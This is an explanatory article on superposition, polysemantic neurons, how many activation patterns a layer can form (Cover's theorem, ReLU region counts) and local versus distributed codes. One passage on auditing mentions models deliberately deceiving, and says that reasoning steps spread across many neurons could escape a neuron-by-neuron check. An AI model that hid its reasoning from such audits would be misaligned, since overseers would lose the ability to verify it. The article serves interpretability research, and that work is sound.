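# Population activation patterns, single neurons and superposition: how much a layer of neurons can encode and how far it can be read neuron by neuron

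## What are neurons, population patterns and features?

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. For any given input, each neuron produces one number, its activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and they have long disagreed about how to read these numbers. Some study what each neuron responds to, while others study all of a layer's activations together as a pattern. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer can carry information that can't be read from any single neuron. But nobody knows in advance which of those patterns a given network uses, or for what.

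Since 2022 the disagreement has centered on superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more properties of the input than it has neurons by letting the representations of those properties overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, and superposition became the leading explanation of why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that this explanation was largely mistaken and that most neurons in large language models are readable as they are. Judging between the two positions requires fairly exact definitions, because several of the terms sound interchangeable but mean different things.

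### A layer of two neurons

Suppose a layer receives two inputs, the number of French words in a sentence and the number of words for dogs. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron 1 has weight 1 on the French count, weight 0 on the dog count, and a constant of −1, so one borrowed word is not enough to activate it. Neuron 2 has weights 0 and 1 and no constant. For "Le chien dort" the counts are 3 and 1, so neuron 1 outputs ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and neuron 2 outputs 1. For "The dog sleeps" the outputs are 0 and 1.

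The pair (2, 1) is the layer's population pattern on the first sentence. It is also a vector, a point in a plane with one axis per neuron. Likewise, the pattern of a layer of N neurons is a point in N-dimensional space. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that, in a plain feedforward network, this vector determines everything the later layers can compute.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French", and it has a value on each input, such as 2. This definition leaves open what counts as one property. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and leaned toward defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron, but they warned against settling on any definition too early.

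The little layer uses a local code, in which each feature has its own neuron. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the structure of the hardware matches the structure of the knowledge. They warned that it seemed so natural that many people simply assumed it was best. In a distributed code, each feature involves several neurons and each neuron helps represent several features. Bau calls this the prevailing view of the brain among neuroscientists. Some codes fall between the two. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrows four ways of encoding colored shapes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, ranging from local through semi-local and semi-distributed to highly distributed.

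### Features as directions

Most work on distributed codes in neural networks assumes that they have a simple form, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that the population pattern h is, at least approximately, a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = Σ fᵢwᵢ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current input, and wᵢ is its feature direction, a fixed vector with one entry per neuron. In the two-neuron layer, the direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for dogs is (0, 1). The pattern for "Le chien dort" is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1). In a local code, every feature direction lies along one neuron's axis. The hypothesis also allows any other direction, so the same formula covers distributed codes.

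"Linear" describes only the last step, from feature values to pattern. Deciding whether a text is sarcastic may take a very nonlinear computation, but the result can still enter the pattern as a multiple of one vector. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues argue that such structure is likely because linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, and a linear function can easily pick out a direction. But *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports features that occupy a small subspace of more than one dimension, so no single direction captures them.

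### Overlap and recovery

Two directions overlap if they are not at right angles, which means that their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is not zero. A plane can hold at most two nonzero directions that are at right angles, and a space of m dimensions can hold at most m that are all at right angles to each other. If a layer represents more features than its space has dimensions, at least two of their directions must therefore overlap. A decoder, any procedure that computes feature values from a population pattern, may then pick up part of one feature while reading another, an error called interference.

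Elhage and colleagues define superposition simply as having more features than dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the experiments, adopt a stricter definition with two conditions:

1. Every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. A single decoder recovers the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

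The measure of recovery is R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the decoded value) / (variance of the true value). A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and always guessing the average gives a score of 0. The definition counts a feature as recovered if its R² is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The smallest case they work through has two features and one dimension. In the earlier example, this could be a single neuron that outputs +1 for a French text, −1 for a text about dogs, and 0 for a text that is neither. The directions are +1 and −1, so they overlap completely. A decoder can report "French" when the output is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and it fails only on French texts about dogs, where the two contributions cancel. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other, the failure occurs once in 10,000 inputs and R² is about 0.99 for both features.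 With a tolerance of, say, 0.05, this is superposition. If both features instead push the neuron to +1, the directions overlap just as much, but no decoder can determine from an output of +1 which feature is present. The second condition is meant to exclude such cases.

The strict definition of superposition does not require more features than dimensions, though people usually have that case in mind. Having more features than dimensions does not guarantee superposition either, because the overlapping values may be unrecoverable.

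### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. Shi and colleagues use a rotation to show why polysemantic neurons are not direct evidence of superposition.

Start with the two-neuron layer, where French has direction (1, 0) and dogs have direction (0, 1), and turn both directions by 45 degrees. French now has direction (0.71, 0.71) and dogs have direction (−0.71, 0.71). The feature values stay the same and the activations change:

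| Sentence | French value | Dog value | Original pattern | Rotated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| The dog sleeps | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Le chien dort | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

Both neurons are now polysemantic. Neuron 2 rises for French and for dogs, while neuron 1 rises for French and falls for dogs. Someone who saw only neuron 1's value of 0.71 could not tell whether the text was strongly French and about a dog, or less strongly French with no dog (a French value of 1 and a dog value of 0 also give 0.71).

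The layer still encodes both features without loss, because the inner product of their new directions is 0.71 × (−0.71) + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0, which means they are at right angles. The inner product of the last sentence's pattern with the French direction is 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 = 2, up to rounding, which recovers the sentence's French value. The inner product with the dog direction likewise gives 1. The features do not interfere at any level of activity, even when both are present, and the first condition for superposition fails. The neurons look mixed only because the features do not line up with the neuron axes, and rotating the features back would make each neuron monosemantic again.

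So a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons when features outnumber neurons, because every feature direction has a nonzero entry for at least one neuron, so at least two features must share a neuron. To tell whether a polysemantic neuron results from superposition, a researcher has to know the feature directions and their inner products, which are unknown in a trained network. The label "polysemantic" is also partly a matter of judgment. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, note that it can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept, and that responses that seem unrelated at first may turn out to share a regularity.

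### Neurons inside a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, so the residual stream after a layer equals the residual stream before it plus the attention output and the MLP output (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into scores for the next token.

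The neurons in this debate are the hidden units of the MLP block. Each computes its activation from the residual stream and then adds to the stream a fixed vector of its own, its output vector, multiplied by the activation. In many current models, including the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, these neurons are gated, which makes them a little more complicated than the ReLU neurons above. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a gated neuron by three weight vectors: a gate vector, an input vector and the output vector. If x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, then

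activation = Swish(gate vector · x) × (input vector · x)

where the dot stands for the inner product. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that the gate vector is the direction for "the next token should be a verb" and the input vector is the direction for the word "review". If a verb is likely and the gate product is 3, Swish gives about 2.9 and the gate is open. An input product of 2 then yields an activation of about 5.7, so the neuron adds its output vector to the stream, while an input product of −2 yields about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts it. If a verb is unlikely and the gate product is −3, Swish gives only about −0.14, and the same two input products yield activations within about 0.3 of zero.

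A gated neuron therefore has two strong states, positive and negative, which can occur on quite different inputs. Researchers call them the neuron's poles and often study them separately. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the input vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does so through its negative pole, by subtracting its output vector. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

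The rotation example applies most naturally to a transformer's residual stream. If one rotated the stream and adjusted all the weights that read from it and write to it, the model would compute the same outputs, so the stream's individual coordinates are not special. In the MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change the result. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for such axes. A privileged basis gives features some reason to line up with neurons but does not force them to. The two spaces may well differ in superposition too. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not among the MLP neurons.

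### Learned features and the case for checking a model

If features do not correspond to single neurons, researchers have to estimate their directions from the activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a pattern h into a much longer list of feature values, and its decoder approximates h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its value, as in the formula of the linear representation hypothesis. The SAE is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most of the values at zero on any one input, in the hope that the few nonzero ones correspond to recognizable properties. Arora and colleagues tested SAEs with eight times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable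 features from a one-layer transformer.

The choice between neurons and learned directions matters to anyone who wants to verify what a model is doing. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features might one day support confidence that the model will never, for instance, deliberately deceive. If every feature had its own neuron, the list of neurons would be that list. Arora and colleagues have the more immediate aim of finding intermediate reasoning steps that a model uses without putting them into words. If the model encodes such a step across many neurons, an auditor who checks the neurons one by one can miss it, just as we can't tell from neuron 1 of the rotated layer alone whether the text mentions a dog.

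An SAE may find the step, but the auditor is then examining an approximation of the model. Arora and colleagues point out that the reconstruction leaves an error term nobody can interpret, and that one learned feature may split into several or absorb part of another. Neurons have no reconstruction error, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) stress in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons also need no additional training or labels. Those advantages matter little if a neuron's activations have no short description, and whether they have one depends on how training arranged the network's features.

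## How many patterns can N neurons form, and what do they buy?

The later layers of a plain feedforward network depend only on a layer's population pattern, so the number of patterns that layer can form limits how many kinds of input the network can treat differently. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons, but the number of independent features the layer can represent does not.

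### Counting on/off patterns

If each neuron is either on or off, each added neuron doubles the number of possible patterns, so N neurons can form 2^N patterns. Ten neurons can form 1,024. If each neuron instead has L levels that later layers can distinguish, N neurons can form L^N patterns.

Many codes keep most neurons off. If exactly k of the N neurons are on, the number of patterns is "N choose k", or N! / (k! (N − k)!). For example, if three of ten neurons are on, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to pick the three in order. This counts each set of three six times, once for each order, so there are 720 / 6 = 120 patterns.

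The table also gives each count in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, and a layer with P patterns can carry at most log₂ P bits.

| Code | 10 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one neuron on | 10 patterns (3.3 bits) | 100 patterns (6.6 bits) |
| Exactly 3 of 10, or 10 of 100, on | 120 patterns (6.9 bits) | 1.7 × 10¹³ patterns (44 bits) |
| Any on/off combination | 1,024 patterns (10 bits) | 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns (100 bits) |
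| Any combination of five levels | 9.8 million patterns (23 bits) | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ patterns (232 bits) |

If 90 of a layer's 100 neurons must be off at any time, the layer can encode less than half as many bits as it could without that limit. It can still form far more patterns than a layer in which only one neuron is on at a time.

### Why the count needs a limit on precision

Real activations are not on or off but vary continuously, so the number of levels depends on how finely a decoder can tell two values apart. Shi and colleagues give the general limit. Let a layer have m neurons whose activations lie between −R and R, and suppose a decoder can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least δ. Each neuron then has at most 1 + 2R/δ levels, and the number of different messages the layer can carry obeys

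log₂(messages) ≤ m log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

With R = 1 and δ = 0.5, the levels are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, as in the last row of the table. Halving δ raises the number of levels from five to nine, which adds only about 0.85 bits per neuron. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the total number of bits, so extra width usually adds much more capacity than extra precision.

With unlimited precision, even one neuron could form infinitely many patterns. It could store the answers to any number of yes/no questions as the digits of its activation, with 0.1011 meaning yes, no, yes, yes. One neuron would then have as much capacity as a million, so counting patterns this way can't explain the benefit of adding neurons. Real hardware has limited precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so a neuron can store at most 16 bits. The useful number of levels is probably much lower, because a tiny change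 in one activation barely alters the weighted sums that the next layer computes.

### Patterns are not features

If a layer must represent d yes/no features that can occur in any combination, a decoder can recover all of them only if each of the 2^d combinations has its own pattern. With N on/off neurons this requires 2^d ≤ 2^N, so d can be at most N. Ten independent features use all 1,024 patterns of ten neurons, and an eleventh would require 2,048. A local code, with one feature per neuron, reaches the same limit. The 2^N patterns can therefore encode N bits, not 2^N independent features. Representing 1,024 independent features would require 2^1024 patterns, and so at least 1,024 neurons.

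Ten neurons can still represent 1,024 things if only one can be present at a time. If every text mentioned exactly one city, for example, the layer could assign a different pattern to each of 1,024 cities. The code fails when the things it represents can occur together. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 stand for Paris, neurons 3 and 4 stand for Rome, and the layer turns on the neurons of every city in the text. A text about both cities turns on neurons 1 to 4, but in a code that uses every pattern, those four neurons already stand for some other city.

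Features in real data fall between these extremes. Only a small share of the possible features is present in any one text. For example, most texts are not in French, and most do not mention dogs. If exactly k of d candidate features are present on each input, the layer needs only "d choose k" patterns, which is far fewer than 2^d when k is small.

Take 1,000 on/off neurons and ten features at a time. For large d, "d choose 10" is close to d¹⁰/10!, and 10! is about 2^21.8. The requirement d¹⁰/10! ≤ 2^1000 therefore gives

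d ≤ 2^((1000 + 21.8)/10) ≈ 2^102

This is about 5 × 10³⁰ candidate features for 1,000 neurons. Sparsity removes the limit of one feature per neuron, but the new limit is so high that other limits must apply first. If only ten features are present at a time, an average feature would occur on about two inputs in every 10³⁰, so no training set would contain it. A decoder with a separate direction for each feature would need 1,000 weights per feature, or about 5 × 10³³ in total, far more than any computer could store.

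The calculation also allows the decoder to be any lookup table, with a separate entry for each of the 2^1000 patterns. A neuron in the next layer is far more limited because it computes a weighted sum, so a more realistic limit has to account for what can be read with weighted sums.

### What a weighted sum can read

A threshold unit is a simple model of a neuron that reads a layer. It outputs "yes" if its weighted sum of the activations is above a threshold and "no" otherwise. The boundary between the two outputs is a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A set of yes/no labels is linearly separable if some hyperplane separates the patterns labeled "yes" from those labeled "no".

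Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labelings of a set of patterns a linear threshold unit can reproduce. There are 2^p ways to assign one of two labels to each of p patterns of N neurons. C(p, N) is the number of these labelings that are linearly separable with the threshold fixed at zero. The count assumes only that the patterns are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent.

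The derivation adds one pattern at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out in a few lines:

1. Start with a separable labeling of the first p patterns and add a new pattern.
2. If some hyperplane that separates the old patterns also passes through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new pattern on either side. The old labeling then gives rise to two new ones.
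3. If no such hyperplane exists, the new pattern can fall on only one side, and the old labeling gives rise to one.
4. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the labelings that double number C(p, N − 1).

This gives a recursion, and repeated use of it gives the full count:

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1

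Every labeling is separable up to p = N, and exactly half are at p = 2N. In wide layers, the separable fraction drops abruptly around 2N. By the formula, a unit with 1,000 weights can reproduce all but about one in a million labelings of 1,800 patterns, but only about one in 100,000 labelings of 2,200 patterns. Cover therefore proposed 2N as the natural capacity of a threshold unit, or two random patterns per adjustable weight.

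A unit that reads 100 on/off neurons can reproduce arbitrary labels for roughly 200 of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible patterns. The weights that fit those labels also determine its output for every other pattern. Real patterns are not random, and real features do not label them arbitrarily. According to the review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), correlated patterns raise the capacity, but it still grows only in proportion to the number of input neurons.

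The smallest example of a property that a threshold unit cannot detect uses two neurons. Suppose neuron 1 is on for French texts and neuron 2 is on for texts about dogs, and the property is "the text is in French or about a dog, but not both" (exclusive or, or XOR). Suppose also that a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ could detect this property by outputting "yes" exactly when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold t. The unit must output "no" when both neurons are off, so t ≥ 0. It must output "yes" when either neuron is on alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the unit wrongly outputs "yes" when both neurons are on.

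Cover's formula gives the same result. An adjustable threshold acts as a third weight, so the number of separable labelings of the four patterns is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The other two of the 16 possible labelings are XOR and its opposite.

The layer's pattern determines whether XOR holds, but a single weighted sum of the two activations can't extract it. If a third neuron turns on exactly when the other two are both on, the sum (neuron 1) + (neuron 2) − 2 × (neuron 3) equals 1 when XOR holds and 0 otherwise. Cover's theorem also applies here because it holds for any quantities computed from the pattern, including products of activations. With the product of the two neurons as a fourth weighted quantity, the count becomes 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, and every labeling is separable.

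As a layer gets wider, the share of yes/no properties that one threshold unit can read becomes tiny. Ten on/off neurons have 1,024 patterns, and so 2^1024 possible yes/no properties. By Cover's formula, a threshold unit can read at most about 2^79 of them. The formula gives only an upper limit here because on/off patterns are not in general position. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) notes that the exact number of threshold functions of n on/off inputs is still unknown. Cover's theorem applies to one yes/no property at a time. Recovering the values of many overlapping features together requires other calculations, which depend on how many features are active at once and on the type of decoder.

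### How many patterns can ReLU networks reach?

The counts so far are for a layer that can produce every on/off pattern. In a network, the weights and inputs determine which patterns occur. A ReLU neuron in the first layer is on for inputs on one side of a hyperplane and off for inputs on the other. With two-dimensional inputs and three such neurons, three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs.

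Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the maximum for one layer of n neurons with n₀ inputs:

regions ≤ Σ (n choose j), summed over j from 0 to n₀

A layer of 96 neurons with two inputs has at most 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions, compared with 2^96 ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ conceivable patterns. If a layer of n neurons has at least n inputs, this upper bound is 2^n, so the geometry doesn't exclude any pattern.

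Within each region a ReLU network computes a single linear function, so researchers have used the number of regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute. Depth can raise it enormously. Montúfar and colleagues describe a layer as folding its input space, as one folds a sheet of paper. Several separate parts of the input space land on top of each other, and any cut made by a later layer then appears in all of them. Repeated folds multiply the number of cuts. For L layers of n neurons each, with n no smaller than n₀, they proved that suitable weights give at least

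⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L − 1)) × Σ (n choose j), summed over j from 0 to n₀

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Three layers of 32 neurons and two inputs can thus form at least 16⁴ × 529, or about 35 million, regions. The same 96 neurons in one layer can't form more than 4,657. The only upper limit Montúfar and colleagues state for the deep network as a whole is 2^N, where N counts the neurons in all its layers.

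These results describe what some choice of weights can achieve. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, asked what happens with typical weights. They proved that, for random weights and under conditions on the gradients and biases, the average number of regions per unit of input volume is at most

(T × number of neurons)^(n₀) / n₀!

when the neurons outnumber the inputs. T is a constant that depends on the gradients and biases but not directly on depth. For a whole network, their heuristic argument suggests about the same formula without T, which gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions for 96 neurons and two inputs.

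Along a straight line through input space, the activation pattern changes only where a neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron switches at most once along the line, while a deeper neuron can switch many times, but only if its weighted sum repeatedly crosses its threshold. This requires either very large swings in the sum or a threshold placed precisely within small ones. Random weights seldom produce either, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that both are also hard to learn through gradient-based training.

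Their theorem does not guarantee that the gradients stay moderate during training, so they also counted regions in trained networks. They trained the three-layer, 96-neuron network to memorize random yes/no labels for random points in a plane, a task in which having many regions should help. The network started with about 4,608 regions. The number grew with the amount the network had to memorize, but only by a small constant factor, and stayed far below 35 million. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference. Networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, behaved similarly in two-dimensional slices through the space of images. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, adds that in some of these experiments shallow networks had slightly more regions than deep ones.

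*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) later reported a similar gap between the estimated number of regions, averaged over five random seeds, and the theoretical maximum. A network with two layers of 128 neurons each had an estimated 4,400 regions, against a maximum of 66 million. A network with four such layers had about 7,060, against a maximum of 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Doubling the depth multiplied the maximum by 66 million but the estimate by only 1.6.

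Real layers can have far more than a few thousand patterns available. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines and planes because the count grows too fast in higher dimensions, and their limit returns to 2^N when a network has no more neurons than inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the 2^N limit applies to the 96-neuron network. By the one-layer formula, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 ReLU neurons, proportions common in transformers, can form up to about 2^3240 on/off patterns, which is far below 2^4000 but still astronomical. The measurements mainly show that depth does not give trained networks exponentially more patterns than the same number of neurons would form in one layer.

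### Which patterns do trained networks use?

A count over the whole input space also does not show where the regions lie. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) tracked the boundaries between regions through long training runs. The boundaries first gathered around the training and test data, then moved away late in training, leaving fewer patterns near each data point than before.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded which on/off pattern each example produced in trained image classifiers. Almost every training image had its own pattern. Even networks with a single hidden layer of 40 to 60 neurons gave nearly every MNIST image a different pattern, but more than 80 percent of random inputs added no new pattern. The networks had divided the input space much more finely where the images were than elsewhere.

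Images of the same digit also had similar patterns. He and colleagues classified each image using only its pattern, giving it the most common label among the images with the nearest patterns. This method correctly classified 98.6 to 99.5 percent of images for five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. However, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found that many ReLU neurons in a trained network were always on or always off across the training data. Such neurons don't increase the number of on/off patterns.

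Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, extended the comparison to networks with smooth activation functions, using each activation's sign in place of on and off. They trained 540 image classifiers of three kinds and classified images by the signs in the last hidden layer. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, the error rate using signs was within 3 percentage points of the full network's. The gap was larger in small networks, so the sizes of the activations carried information that the signs did not.

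They then flipped the signs of 20 percent of the neurons in every hidden layer, which reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, the chance level for ten classes. When they kept the sign of every activation but replaced its size with a random number, residual networks, whose layers add their outputs to a running vector, had 93 to 95 percent accuracy. Plain feedforward networks lost about 32 to 36 percentage points with ReLU and two similar activation functions, but only about 2 points with tanh, which treats positive and negative sums symmetrically.

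The comparison favors the signs partly because Göring and colleagues restored the original signs at every layer when they randomized the sizes, but let the effects of flipped signs spread through the network. Normally, wrong sizes in one layer would change signs in the next. Flipping the sign of an active ReLU neuron also gives it a negative output, which is otherwise impossible, so part of the damage may come from activations unlike any that occurred in training. The task also needs little information, since a choice among 100 classes takes fewer than 7 bits and the signs of 1,024 neurons can carry up to 1,024 bits.

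In a final experiment, Göring and colleagues tested whether spreading inputs over more dissimilar patterns helps. They added a penalty during training that pushed apart the sign patterns of images in the same class. The networks still classified their training images accurately, but their accuracy on new images fell sharply.

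## When does a population code involve superposition?

A layer can spread information over many neurons in two ways, both called "distributed representation". In what Olah calls composition, the layer represents independent features, such as colors and shapes, and describes an object by combining them. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Olah distinguishes the two using Thorpe's 1989 set of four codes for colored shapes, all of which use on/off neurons.

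### Four codes for colored shapes

Suppose there are four colors (green, red, blue and black) and four shapes (square, circle, triangle and star). This gives 16 possible objects, and for now only one appears at a time.

- The local code has one neuron for each pair of a color and a shape, so it needs 16 neurons.
- The semi-local code has one neuron for each color and one for each shape, eight in all. A green square turns on "green" and "square". This is composition without superposition.
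- In the semi-distributed code, green turns on neurons A and B, and square turns on D and E. To fill out the example with six neurons, let red turn on B and C, blue A and C, and black all three, and let D, E and F encode the shapes in the same way. Four colors now share three dimensions, so the colors are in superposition with each other, and so are the shapes. Colors still combine freely with shapes.
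- The highly distributed or dense code has four neurons and gives each object one of their 16 patterns. Olah calls this maximal superposition. Its features are the 16 pairs, as in the local code, and no longer the colors and shapes.

All four codes distinguish the 16 objects, but they differ in what a threshold unit in the next layer can compute from them. There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to divide 16 objects into "yes" and "no", and the table gives how many of these one unit can compute from each code.

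| Code | Neurons | Readable divisions | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 | No confusion |
| Semi-local | 8 | 6,902 | Unclear which color goes with which shape |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 6,902 | The same, and two colors can look like a third |
| Dense | 4 | 1,882 | Two objects can look like a third |

With the local code, the unit gives positive weights to the objects it should accept. With the semi-local code, it adds a weight for the color to a weight for the shape. For each color, it therefore accepts all shapes whose weights exceed some cutoff. So for any two colors, the shapes it accepts in one color include all those it accepts in the other. In total, 6,902 divisions have this form. They include "green", "green or red" and "green square", but not "black circles and red triangles, without black triangles or red circles", which is a form of XOR.

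The semi-distributed code allows the same 6,902 divisions with two fewer neurons. For example, a unit can detect green by computing A + B − 2C, which is 2 for green, 0 for black and −1 for red and blue. The superposition does not impair the readout as long as only one color appears at a time.

With the dense code, a unit can still pick out any single object, but colors are harder. Each color has four of the 16 patterns, and there are 1,820 ways to choose those four. A threshold unit can separate only 88 of these sets from the other 12 patterns. If the code assigns patterns to objects at random, the chance that a unit can read "green" is therefore about 5 percent.

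A property can be readable from a code without being a feature of that code. A unit can detect green in the local code by adding up the four neurons for green objects, but Olah argues that it would be wrong to say the code has a color feature. The same caution applies to linear probes, the trained weighted sums that researchers use to test whether a network represents something.

### Two objects at once

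If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the local code represents them unambiguously by turning on two neurons. The semi-local code turns on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", which is also its pattern for a red square and a blue circle. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. One remedy is to add neurons for particular combinations of features, which moves the code back toward a local one.

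The semi-distributed code also has the binding problem, and its superposition adds a second problem. A green square and a red square together turn on A, B, C, D and E, which is also the pattern for a single black square. A decoder can't tell the two cases apart if the neurons are only on or off. If they had levels and their activations added up, B would be at 2 and a decoder could notice the difference. In the dense code, as with Paris and Rome earlier, two objects together can form the pattern of a third. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls such falsely indicated objects "ghost" items. He says that a dense code can hold one item at a time, a sparse code several and a local code an unlimited number.

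Superposition can also help with binding. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that adding the vectors for a duck and a capybara loses the information about which animal is sitting on the other. A network could instead multiply the vector x for the upper animal by one fixed matrix, multiply the vector y for the lower animal by another, and store

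r = Ax + By

If A and B are random rotations and the original feature directions are nearly at right angles, the directions for "duck on top" and "duck below" will also be nearly at right angles. An inner product with either direction then recovers roughly the right value. But each feature now needs two directions in the same space, which increases the interference.

### Composition and superposition compete for patterns

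Eight on/off neurons can form 256 patterns, but the semi-local code uses only 16 of them when objects appear one at a time. For instance, it never turns on the neurons for two colors together. The semi-distributed code uses 16 of 64 patterns, and the dense code uses all 16 of its patterns. Superposition saves neurons by using patterns that would otherwise go unused, which Olah calls "holes" in the space of combinations.

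Suppose eight neurons each represent a different yes/no feature, such as large, striped or moving, and the features can occur in any combination. All 256 activation patterns can then occur, and describing an object takes all eight neurons. But no two feature directions overlap, because each feature has its own neuron. A code can therefore be as distributed as its neurons allow, in the sense that it uses every pattern, without any superposition.

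The list of patterns a layer forms isn't enough to determine which kind of code it has. Four neurons that form all 16 patterns could be encoding 16 unrelated objects, one at a time, which involves superposition, or four independent features in every combination, which doesn't. Olah therefore sees composition and superposition as competing uses of the same patterns, although sparse features allow a mixture of the two.

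### Why a dense code can generalize worse

Much of a dense code's exponential capacity is of little use. Foldiak and Endres (2008) estimate in *Sparse coding* that about 40 extra neurons would cover the number of moments in a lifetime.

The dense code loses a useful relation between similar objects. Suppose a unit learns that green circles and green triangles are edible, with each example adding 1 to the weight of every active neuron. In the semi-local code, "green" gets weight 2, and "circle" and "triangle" get weight 1 each. A green square, which the unit has never seen, then scores 2, while a red square scores 0. In a local code, the green square would also score 0, because its neuron was not active in either example.

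In a dense code, the green circle might be 1100, the green triangle 0110, the green square 0001 and the red star 1110. The same learning rule then produces the weights 1, 2, 1 and 0. The green square scores 0 and the red star scores 4, so the unit wrongly generalizes to the red star instead of the green square.

Hinton and colleagues describe generalization and interference as the same effect. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights from the neurons active for chimpanzees. If gorillas have a similar pattern, the network will now predict that they like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't, the corrections cancel the change in the weights from the neurons that all apes share, leaving the fact stored in the weights from the neurons specific to chimpanzees. This works only because the apes' patterns overlap in a part that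 represents "ape", and the same kind of overlap between unrelated items causes harmful interference.

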